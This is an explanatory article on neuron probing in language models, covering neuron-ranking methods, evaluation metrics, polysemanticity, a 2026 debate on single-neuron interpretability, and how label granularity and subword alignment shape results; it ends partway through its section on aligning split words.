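# Datasets for probing neurons for linguistic concepts

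## What neuron probing is and what the dataset does in it

Neuron probing is a method for locating linguistic information inside a language model. A researcher takes text labeled for a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, runs it through the model, and records the numbers the model computes. The researcher then looks for numbers that vary with the property and tests how few of them are enough to tell a plural from a singular. The method developed in natural language processing around 2018 and is now part of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work.

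Neuron probing requires a model and a labelled dataset. The model is usually ready-made, but the researcher chooses the dataset, and much of what a study reports about a neuron depends on that choice.

### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token and passes an updated list to the next layer. In the base version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is often used in probing research, each list holds 768 numbers. A neuron, in the broad sense of the word, is one position in this list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token in a given context. The same word gets different activations in different sentences. Otherwise, the model could not distinguish the singular "make" in "I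 make" from the plural "make" in "they make".

Authors differ in how broadly they define "neuron". *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the word for a single dimension of the output of any component, so a BERT layer has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) has 64. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) uses "neuron" and "dimension" as synonyms. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, based on the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), in each transformer layer. This block expands a token's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and reduces the result to the original length. The neurons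 are the numbers just after the nonlinear function.

One argument for the narrow use is that the nonlinear function inside the MLP acts on one number at a time, which makes individual numbers there likelier to carry a meaning of their own. The lists that pass between layers, by contrast, go in and out of matrix multiplications, so one could in principle rotate their coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves the same. There is then no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean something. Even so, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two such coordinates in multilingual BERT largely separate English past tense from present, so neurons in the broad sense can be meaningful too. But results about "neurons" in BERT and in a recent model may concern different kinds of object, and different numbers of them. The models that Gurnee and colleagues studied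 have from about 12,000 MLP neurons in the smallest to about 524,000 in the largest.

In this literature, a concept is a linguistic property that some pieces of text have and others lack. Sajjad and colleagues define it loosely as a group of words that share such a property, such as words ending in "ed", gerunds, or names of cities. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the concept is present.

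### From labelled text to a ranked list

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) followed the usual procedure in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They took sentences in nine languages from Universal Dependencies, a large multilingual collection of grammatically analysed text. The words were labelled for 13 attributes, such as number, gender and tense. They fed the sentences to multilingual BERT and recorded the activations at layers 2, 7 and 12, averaging over the tokens when the model split a word into several. For each attribute, they left out words to which it does not apply, so the search for gender neurons in English excluded "pizza".

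Next, the researcher scores every neuron by how closely it tracks the attribute and sorts the neurons by score to get the neuron ranking. To check the ranking, the researcher trains a new probe on only the top *k* neurons and measures how well it predicts the labels of held-out text, which was not used in training. The researcher then repeats the test with larger values of *k*. The concept is concentrated in a few neurons if ten do nearly as well as all 768, and spread across many if accuracy rises slowly until all of them are included.

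Probing starts from a concept and looks for neurons associated with it. It needs labeled data, so it can only find neurons for concepts that somebody has annotated. The opposite method, which starts from a neuron and collects the text that activates it, needs no labels.

### Scoring the neurons

The simplest score is a difference of means. Let $\mu_n(C)$ be the average activation of neuron $n$ over the tokens that have the concept, and $\mu_n(\hat C)$ its average over the tokens that lack it:

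$$r_n = |\mu_n(C) - \mu_n(\hat C)|$$

Antverg and Belinkov introduced this as a ranking method, called Probeless because it trains no probe. For an attribute with more than two values, such as case, they add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The score takes seconds to compute. However, it is computed separately for each neuron, so it cannot identify two neurons that are informative only in combination. It also depends on the scale of the activations, so a neuron with a wide range can outrank one with a narrower range that separates the classes better. As a remedy, Sajjad and colleagues describe rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before computing the score.

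A linear probe scores all neurons together. It gives each neuron a weight $\theta_n$, adds up the weighted activations, and turns the sum into a probability that the token has the concept. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss small, where $c_w$ is the correct label of token $w$ and $a(w)$ its activations:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{w} \log P_\theta(c_w \mid a(w)) + \lambda_1 \sum_n |\theta_n| + \lambda_2 \sum_n \theta_n^2$$

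The first term penalises wrong predictions. The other two penalise large weights, and the researcher sets their strength through $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A neuron's score is the size of its weight, $|\theta_n|$, so the penalties affect the ranking. The L1 penalty (the one with $\lambda_1$) pushes most weights to exactly zero and so favours a few specialised neurons. The L2 penalty shrinks weights without removing them, and tends to spread the weight across neurons that carry the same signal. Ranking neurons by the weights of a supervised linear probe goes back to *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which uses both penalties, a combination called the elastic net.

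A k-sparse probe puts the limit on the number of neurons directly. It minimises the prediction loss subject to

$$\|\theta\|_0 \le k$$

where $\|\theta\|_0$ counts the non-zero weights. With *k* = 1 the probe has to name a single neuron. Finding the best set for larger *k* is hard, because the number of candidates explodes: 768 neurons already allow about 75 million different sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first keep only the neurons with the largest mean differences. From there they either prune step by step, retraining on the survivors each time, or, for small *k*, run an exact solver that can prove it has found the best set.

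The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fits a bell-shaped distribution over all dimensions for each value of the attribute. These distributions provide a probe for any subset of neurons without retraining. The method then adds neurons one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step. They applied it to 36 languages and found that about 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough, on average, to recover a reasonable share of what the model encodes about an attribute.

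These methods agree only in part. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) tested six of them on three models, and the best performers shared a little over 60% of their top neurons. The mean difference method, though crude, agreed most with the other methods.

### Testing the list

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide when one label is much commoner than the others. On Latin, the probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reached slightly over 65% averaged over attributes, which sounds respectable until one learns that always guessing the commonest value scores 65% too. For yes-or-no concepts researchers therefore count four things: true positives (TP), where the probe says yes and the label agrees; false positives (FP), where it says yes wrongly; false negatives (FN), where it misses a real case; and true negatives. From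 these come

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that the probe identifies. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

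Precision and recall are often more informative separately than combined in F1. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for passive verbs in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they found a neuron with high recall and low precision. It fired on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles that modify nouns. Their search for verbs in general found a neuron in the next layer with high precision and low recall. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both neurons seem to respond to consistent categories that don't match the standard grammatical ones.

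A high score is also weak evidence of a good ranking, because the score depends on the classifier too. Fan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech from randomly chosen BERT neurons. It was 81% accurate with 30 neurons and 92% with 100, compared with 98% for the best ranking method, partly because a classifier can memorise words. Antverg and Belinkov paired rankings with classifiers that had not produced them. In about half of their 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one classifier did better with random or deliberately reversed rankings than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. Even a perfect ranking shows only where information is encoded, not whether the model uses it.

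### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants a neuron for plural nouns and has a tiny dataset of five words. One neuron gives these activations:

| Word | Plural noun? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | yes | 2.1 |
| cats | yes | 1.9 |
| ideas | yes | 2.0 |
| dog | no | 0.2 |
| idea | no | 0.1 |

The neuron's activation averages 2.0 on the plurals and 0.15 on the singulars, a difference of 1.85. If the researcher labels a word plural whenever the activation exceeds 1.0, precision and recall are both 1, so this looks like a plural-noun neuron.

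If the verb "runs" (as in "she runs") is added to the negative examples and the neuron's activation on it is 1.8, the average for the negatives rises to 0.7 and the mean difference drops to 1.3. At the same threshold, there are three true positives and one false positive, so precision falls to 3/4. Recall stays at 1, and F1 is about 0.86.

The model and the neuron are the same as before. Only a word in the dataset has changed, but the most natural reading is now that the neuron may respond to a final "s", whatever its grammatical function. A plural that doesn't end in "s", such as "mice", would help to decide, but "mice" isn't in the data. What the neuron seems to mean therefore depends on the dataset. A researcher who had built the dataset from a list of nouns would never have seen "runs", and would have reported a plural-noun neuron with a perfect score.

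### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Unlike the neuron in the example, which had one simple job, many real neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) develops using very small networks. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions. For example, two neurons span a plane, which can hold five features as directions spread evenly around a circle. As long as two of the five rarely occur in the same token, the model can mostly identify which one is present, but each neuron responds to several features.

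People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, and the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly objects. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation for it. A model with enough neurons to give each feature its own could still store features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, and every neuron would then respond to several features without any superposition.

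Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word expressions, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Their negative examples were word pairs that shared one of the two words, so a neuron for "security" alone would fail. For each expression, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from the negative examples. But when they tested these neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model apparently recovers the meaning by combining neurons. Three neurons that all fire on "social security" overlap in little else, and the sum of their activations separates the expression almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

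A probing dataset covers a small part of what a polysemantic neuron responds to, and within that part the neuron can look monosemantic. The score does not reveal this, because it counts errors only on the text supplied. More text helps up to a point. In a sample of 300 million tokens, the "prime factors" neuron seemed to respond to a mix of phrases, but in 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on German words beginning with "Schönhe". Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that appear truly monosemantic, including one for French text, but they did not consider this proven, because any sample could miss a sufficiently rare second trigger.

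### The 2026 debate over single neurons

In 2026, researchers began to dispute how much of this carries over to current models. Anthropic (2023) had argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field moved to sparse autoencoders, extra networks that learn to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those autoencoders' features.

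The bluntest statement came in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the older view and now thinks the evidence for it was misread. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The essay argues that most apparent mixtures grew out of a single theme. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

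In many recent models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If a neuron's activation is +2 on half the plural nouns and –2 on the other half, its mean over plurals is zero, and a score based on the difference in means would miss it. Scoring the positive and negative parts separately would catch it.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a newer Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, but they grant that some are genuinely polysemantic.

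Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, examine what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work asked what makes it fire. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron firing on unrelated inputs. One of their examples, in a Llama model, pushes the output towards "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, but a probing dataset labels the input, so there the neuron would appear to respond to two unrelated topics, computer security and scripture.

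This is still disputed. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply leaves the 90% figure for a later test. In vision, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons explain AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, less completely and less intelligibly than the principal components of its activations do. This is probably weak evidence about language models of 2026, because AlexNet is very old and Cammarata traces similar trouble in another early vision model to design faults that later architectures fixed.

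The new results make it more reasonable to look for single neurons. However, they concern MLP neurons in large recent models, while much of the literature on linguistic concepts uses BERT's layer outputs or small models like the one with the "prime factors" neuron. A neuron with a single function also may not match any label linguists use, as the passive-verb neuron shows. Labelled data still have a practical advantage too. In a test on harmful text, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen without labels beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

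The choice of text also affects the optimists' figures. Tigges and colleagues report that a written description of a neuron lets another model predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron will fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is about the easiest contrast. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked Goodfire which prompts and documents its findings rest on, and proposed trying the same methods on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

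## How fine the labels should be

The labels of a probing dataset define the concept the researcher is looking for. The researcher chooses their granularity, meaning how finely they divide the language. For example, the word "receives" is a verb, a present-tense verb, and a third-person singular present-tense verb. All three labels are correct, but a neuron that matches one of them exactly will match the other two badly.

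### One sentence under four schemes

Linguists have published several ready-made sets of labels, or tagsets. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues applies some of them to the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". The first six words come out like this:

| Scheme | Obama | receives | Netanyahu | in | the | capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | NNP | VBZ | NNP | IN | DT | NN |
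| Semantic tag | PER | ENS | PER | REL | DEF | CON |
| Chunk | B-NP | B-VP | B-NP | B-PP | B-NP | I-NP |
| CCG supertag | `NP` | `((S[dcl]\NP)/PP)/NP` | `NP` | `PP/NP` | `NP/N` | `N` |

(The survey tags "capital" as REL, which belongs to words such as "of". CON, the tag for ordinary nouns, fits better.)

The part-of-speech tags come from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. VBZ, one of six verb tags, marks a third-person singular present-tense verb. The full set has 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and symbols, though some studies count only 44 in all.

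The 73 semantic tags, in 13 groups, sort words by meaning. They separate "Obama" (a person) from "USA" (a place), which the Penn Treebank labels as proper nouns. They also give "in" and the possessive "'s" the same tag, REL, because both express a relation, while the Penn Treebank gives them different tags.

Chunk labels divide a sentence into short phrases. Each phrase type has two labels, B for the first word and I for any later word, so eleven types give 22 labels.

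A combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) supertag records how a word combines with its neighbours. `PP/NP` means that "in" needs a noun phrase on its right to form a prepositional phrase. A backslash means that the phrase a word needs is on its left. In the example, "the" combines with "capital" to form a noun phrase, and "in" combines with that noun phrase to form a prepositional phrase. "Receives" then takes "Netanyahu" and the prepositional phrase on its right and "Obama" on its left to form `S[dcl]`, a declarative sentence. In the shorter sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu", the verb would have the tag `(S[dcl]\NP)/NP`, because there is no prepositional phrase to take. One word form can therefore have many supertags, and the full set has 1,272.

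A larger tagset is a finer version of a smaller one only if each of its labels fits inside one of the smaller set's labels. The six Penn verb tags all fit inside "verb", so a researcher can merge them to get a coarser label for the same concept. Chunk labels and parts of speech don't nest in either direction. "Obama" and "capital" are both nouns but have different chunk labels, while "Obama" and "the" have the same chunk label but are different parts of speech. Moving from parts of speech to chunks therefore changes the concept being labelled.

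### Reading a mismatch from precision and recall

When a neuron is broader or narrower than a label, the mismatch usually shows up in precision or recall. In a dataset with 100 verbs, 30 of them in the past tense, a neuron that fires on exactly those 30 has perfect precision and recall for the label "past-tense verb". For the label "verb", its precision is still 1, but its recall is 0.3 because it misses the other 70 verbs. A neuron that fires on exactly the 100 verbs has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3 for "past-tense verb".

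F1 is about 0.46 in both mismatched cases. In general, if the narrower category has $m$ members and the broader one has $n$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{m+n}$$

whichever of the two is the label. A middling F1 can therefore reveal a mismatch but not its direction. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron's concept is broader than the label, and high precision with low recall suggests that it is narrower. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a label for French text and a neuron that fires only on French nouns, which would have high precision and low recall.

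The passive-verb and general verb neurons they found in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they studied, show both patterns. The passive-verb neuron has high recall and low precision, so it seems to need a broader label. The next broader label, "verb", would probably fit worse, because the extra firings are on neighbouring prepositions and on participles in phrases like "the letter written yesterday". A label like "passive construction" would be closer, but none of the four schemes above has one.

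The general verb neuron has the opposite scores and seems to need a narrower label. It misses passives, verbs that modify nouns, plural main verbs, and past participles in some grammatical roles. It favours infinitives, but "infinitive" would be too narrow because the neuron also fires on many other verbs. For both neurons, the scores correctly show whether the label is too broad or too narrow, but switching to the next broader or narrower tag in the tagset doesn't fix the mismatch.

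Precision and recall also depend on the activation threshold at which the researcher counts a neuron as firing. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, and giving positive examples more weight in training has the opposite effect. A pattern that appears at only one threshold is therefore weak evidence about breadth.

Polysemantic neurons also tend to have high recall and low precision. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for two-word expressions such as "social security", all with higher recall than precision. The false positives were unrelated phrases, so no broader concept would cover them. Reading the false positives helps show whether a broader label is needed. If they resemble the positives, as the prepositions beside passive verbs do, the label is probably too narrow, but a broader label won't help if they have nothing in common. Tigges and colleagues report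 that most neurons in recent models have one dominant role. If they are right, a broad concept is the more likely explanation for high recall with low precision in those models.

A similar ambiguity arises when one neuron predicts a label poorly but several together predict it well. Gurnee and colleagues use the label "athlete" as an example. The model might store the concept in superposition, across several polysemantic neurons, or it might have a separate neuron for each kind of athlete, so that "athlete" is the union of finer concepts. In superposition, several neurons fire on the same athlete's name, whereas in a union only the neuron for that person's sport fires.

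This test doesn't work for a concept that is an intersection of others. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. All three would fire together, as in superposition, though each has a clear meaning.

Even the finer labels may be wrong. When tested on a wider range of text, the neurons labeled for particular kinds of athlete responded to almost anything about the sport. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seems to respond to text related to Canada.

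### Does syntax need more neurons?

Granularity also affects how many neurons a concept appears to need. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, counted neurons for all four schemes in four models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT. They joined the outputs of BERT's 13 layers (counting the input embeddings as a layer), which gave each word 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. They trained a linear probe with the elastic-net penalty on all of these neurons and ranked them by weight. Then they retrained the probe on the top neurons, adding 1% at a time, until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of the full probe's. They also tried a limit of two points.

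| Task | Labels | Training sentences | BERT neurons (0.5-point limit) | BERT neurons (2-point limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 36,557 | 400 | 250 |
| Semantic tag | 73 | 36,928 | 400 | 250 |
| Chunk | 22 | 8,881 | 1,000 | 600 |
| CCG supertag | 1,272 | 39,101 | 1,500 | 698 |

Durrani and colleagues concluded that syntax (chunks and supertags) is spread over more neurons than word-level properties. In the other three models, too, chunks needed more neurons than parts of speech or semantic tags, and supertags needed the most.

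The tasks also differ in their number of labels, however. A probe that distinguishes 1,272 labels may well need more neurons than one that distinguishes 44, whatever the labels are about, so the figure for supertags is hard to interpret. The figure for chunks is better evidence, because chunking has the fewest labels and still needs two and a half times as many neurons as parts of speech.

But chunking also had less than a quarter as many training sentences as any other task. With less data, the probe's weights are noisier and useful neurons can rank low, so the probe may need more neurons to reach the same accuracy. Cutting the other training sets to chunking's 8,881 sentences and repeating the search would show how much of the gap remains.

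The tasks also differed in their L1 penalty, which concentrates the weights on a few neurons when it is strong. For BERT, the automatic search for settings chose a penalty a hundred times stronger for parts of speech than for supertags, and ten times stronger than for chunks. This could have produced some of the difference in neuron counts, but not all of it. In the transformer version of ELMo, another of the four models, parts of speech and chunks had identical penalties, and chunks still needed twice as many neurons (860 against 430).

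Redundancy is a more serious problem. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) repeated the analysis with a one-point limit. They selected 5% of neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags, 10% for chunks, and 15% for supertags and for the grammatical relations between pairs of words. They then retrained the probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In BERT, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 94.1% on parts of speech and from 95.0% to 92.6% on chunks.

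In multilingual BERT, the ranking made almost no difference to the scores for English parts of speech. The top 5% of neurons scored 94.60%, a random 5% scored 94.55%, and the lowest-ranked 5% scored 94.48%, the same as all the neurons together. The 400 neurons in the table are therefore sufficient, but a great many other sets would do nearly as well, so these neurons are not the one place where BERT represents parts of speech.

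Recent work has the same problem. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes worked well with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Probes on random neurons also reached nontrivial accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that the information is spread across most layers. Grammaticality and supertags are both syntactic, yet the grammaticality study needed about ten neurons and the supertag study needed 1,500. The studies used different models and methods, so these numbers are not directly comparable. But the number of labels alone could account for much of the difference, because a yes-or-no label needs only one boundary and 1,272 labels need many.

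### Open and closed word classes

Labels in the same tagset can need very different numbers of neurons, which a total for the tagset doesn't show. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* counted how many neurons made up the top 25% of the probe's weight for each label in recurrent translation networks. Open classes such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, which constantly gain new members, took several dozen neurons each. Closed classes, such as question adverbs ("when", "where"), took fewer than ten, and the names of the months took a couple. Durrani and colleagues found a similar split in transformers, where determiners and numbers needed as few as ten neurons.

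Their explanation is that open-class words occur in more varied contexts. The breadth of the label probably matters too. There are twelve months and many thousands of nouns, so a "month" neuron only has to respond to a handful of word forms. Nine of the ten words that most strongly activated one such neuron were months, and the other was "presidential". If breadth does matter, dividing "noun" into smaller semantic classes should produce concepts that are each spread over fewer neurons. The evidence for this is mixed. Months fit the pattern, but "location", another semantic tag, was still spread over many neurons. Location is also an open class, so a finer label seems to help most when it also has a short list of members.

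Splitting a label can change the combined ranking of neurons even when the model and the text stay the same. The method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* pools the few neurons with the largest weights for every label, then repeats with a larger share of the weight. A tagset with six verb tags therefore gives verbs six chances to put neurons near the top of the ranking, rather than the one chance they get from a single verb tag.

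In the same study, a search using a coarse tag for French future-tense verbs found a single neuron. With finer tags that separated "he will" forms from "they will" forms, the search found several neurons that lined up with the first one. The researchers took this to mean that the model recognises a hierarchy of properties. That may be so, but someone who used only one of the tagsets would have reported either one neuron for the future tense or several for its forms.

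### The theory behind the labels

Two datasets can label the same property in the same text differently because they follow different linguistic theories. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) tested how much this matters for semantic roles, the labels for who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the giver, Mary the recipient, and the book the thing given.

PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet label the roles in a sentence at different levels of detail. PropBank numbers the roles of each verb (Arg0, Arg1 and so on), and Arg0 is usually the one who acts. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, that apply to all verbs. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and gives each situation its own roles, so buying has a Buyer, a Seller and Money. In the English data, labeling the same sentences took 5 different labels with PropBank,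 23 with VerbNet and 189 with FrameNet.

Their probe predicted a role from a verb and one of its participants in multilingual BERT, and learned how much weight to give each layer separately for the two words. For the participant, it relied mostly on the layers that are useful for grammatical relations, whichever scheme supplied the labels. For the verb, it used the layers associated with grammar when trained on PropBank labels, but lower layers that hold information about the word itself when trained on VerbNet and FrameNet labels. This makes sense, because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference, since the English scores were 96%, 94% and 92%.

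The German results show that the number of labels was not the cause. German PropBank has only ten role labels, but the probe used similar parts of the model for it as for VerbNet and FrameNet. Researchers created its annotations by converting a FrameNet corpus to PropBank's numbering, and the numbers are consistent within a FrameNet situation rather than across all verbs. The probe therefore used different parts of the model for two datasets with the same scheme name and similarly short lists of labels.

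Kuznetsov and Gurevych studied layers, not single neurons, but a ranking of neurons from all layers would probably shift in the same way, because the useful neurons would lie in different layers. Results for grammatical relations could also shift, because English has at least three schemes for them, which differ in their labels and in which word of a pair they treat as the head.

### Do models divide language as linguists do?

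Labels from linguistics are practical because annotators have written guidelines to follow and other researchers can repeat the search on another model or language. There is also direct evidence that some of these categories correspond to structure inside models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the units that respond most strongly to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven open-weight models. Different kinds of agreement had overlapping units, such as those for a subject and its verb ("the dogs run") and those for a determiner and its noun ("these dogs"). They found the same overlap in Russian and Chinese, and the units contributed causally to the models' performance on syntax. Linguists defined agreement as a category long before language models existed, so this is a good argument for using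 their labels, and for merging the kinds of agreement for general questions.

Some recent work uses very coarse labels. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) searched Llama-3-8B for neurons tied to four classes: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each label gave the class of the word the model was about to produce, and a classifier could reliably predict that class from the key neurons. But with labels this coarse, a "verb" neuron could be a neuron for the past tense, and researchers could not tell from the labels.

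The opposing view is that models group words in their own way. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared groups of words with similar representations in seven models against existing tags, and counted a match when at least 90% of a group shared a tag. For one version of BERT, only 13% of the groups matched a Penn part-of-speech tag. Merging the fine tags into 27 coarser ones raised this to 42%. Matches with syntactic labels were rarer, at most 7% for chunks and 14% for supertags in any model.

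They conclude that models often learn the coarse hierarchy of language without following its finer categories. The rise from 13% to 42% supports this less than it seems to, because merging tags can easily create matches but never break them. If all words shared one tag, every group would match. A better comparison would merge tags at random into classes of the same sizes and measure how much less the matches increase.

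*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) faces the same difficulty with emotions. Models named the emotion in a text more accurately when they had fewer options. For Gemma-2-9B, the F1 score averaged over the labels was 0.25 with 28 emotions, 0.35 with seven, and 0.41 with four kinds of sentiment. A control analysis in the paper shows that this improvement alone does not establish that the model represents emotions coarsely, because fewer options make any classification easier.

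Word senses provide evidence in the other direction. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) examined cases in which models wrongly judged whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With coarse sense labels, annotators attributed 32 errors to the models making finer distinctions than the dataset and none to coarser ones. With fine labels, the numbers were 31 and 14. So the models mostly split meanings that the labels grouped together. These results concern the models' answers, not their neurons, but they are a reason not to assume that models always make coarser distinctions.

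People also disagree about fine distinctions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), lexicographers reviewed 307 items. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.60 for fine senses and 0.81 for coarse ones. The best models agreed with the reviewers at 0.55 and 0.81. On hard items, making only the labels coarser raised the models' accuracy from about 65% to between 87% and 89%. When experts disagree this much, a neuron that doesn't match the fine label may match the label another expert would choose, so a probe's errors on such labels are partly due to the labels themselves.

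Models probably have some of the same broad categories as linguists, but many of their finer distinctions differ. Agreement seems to be a shared category, while the passive-verb neuron shows that a finer category can have unexpected boundaries.

### When to merge and when to split

It makes sense to start from the finest tagset that annotators can apply consistently and to keep the original tags after merging, because labels can be merged with a line of code but splitting them requires new annotation.

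Fine tags let the researcher check how often a neuron fires under each tag, as well as its overall precision or recall. Suppose a supposed verb neuron fires on 95% of past-tense verbs and 90% of past participles, but on only 5% of present-tense forms. The label "verb" is too broad for it, and the rates for each tag show where to split the label. If the misses are spread evenly over all six verb tags, splitting won't help, and the neuron may be noisy or one of several that together detect verbs.

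Merging two labels is reasonable when annotators can't reliably tell them apart or when the search keeps finding the same neurons for both. It also helps when a label is too rare to score. Many of the 1,272 supertags are bound to have few examples, and precision and recall are unreliable when computed on a handful of words. The alternative is to drop rare labels. Kuznetsov and Gurevych did this in some of their tasks, keeping at most the 250 most frequent labels. Dropping rare labels makes the results more stable but limits them to the common labels.

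The right granularity can also depend on model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting on the internet. Probing with the single label "all capitals" would then find a clear neuron in the small model but only partial matches in the large one, and the larger model could appear to have lost the concept. The effect is not universal, since the number of neurons needed for parts of speech hardly changed with size in their experiments. But comparisons across models are safer when the dataset has both the coarse label and its subdivisions.

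Researchers should choose how fine to make the labels using one part of the data and compute the final scores on another. Anyone who keeps redrawing a label until it fits a neuron will eventually get a high score, even if the neuron has no consistent meaning.

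## Labels on words, spans and sentences

Most corpora label individual words, but a language model computes activations for tokens, and many words consist of several tokens. Researchers therefore have to decide which activation goes with which label. They face the same decision when a label covers a phrase or a whole sentence.

### Aligning a split word

Suppose a text begins "The students unpacked", and the corpus labels "unpacked" as a past-tense verb. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might divide the word into "un", "pack" and "ed". The researcher matches the label to these tokens by comparing character positions. Counting from zero, "unpacked" occupies characters 13–20. The tokens occupy 13–14, 15–18 and 19–20, so all three belong to the labelled word.

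The neuron now has three activations for one verb. If they are 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5, the result depends on how the researcher combines them:

| Policy | What the probe receives | Result at a threshold of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last piece | 2.5 | one true positive |
| Average the pieces | 1.0 | one false negative |
| Label every piece | 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5 | one true positive, two false negatives |

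When a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Durrani and colleagues keep only the activations for the last piece. This can miss a neuron that responds to an earlier part of the word, such as "un". It also favours neurons that respond to endings, so a neuron for the letters "ed" can be mistaken for a past-tense neuron.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues average a neuron's activations over the pieces of a word, as do Antverg and Belinkov. This covers the whole word but dilutes the activation of a neuron that fires on only one piece. Such a neuron therefore scores lower on words with many pieces, which tend to be long or rare. The average also doesn't show whether a neuron fired strongly on one piece or weakly on all of them.

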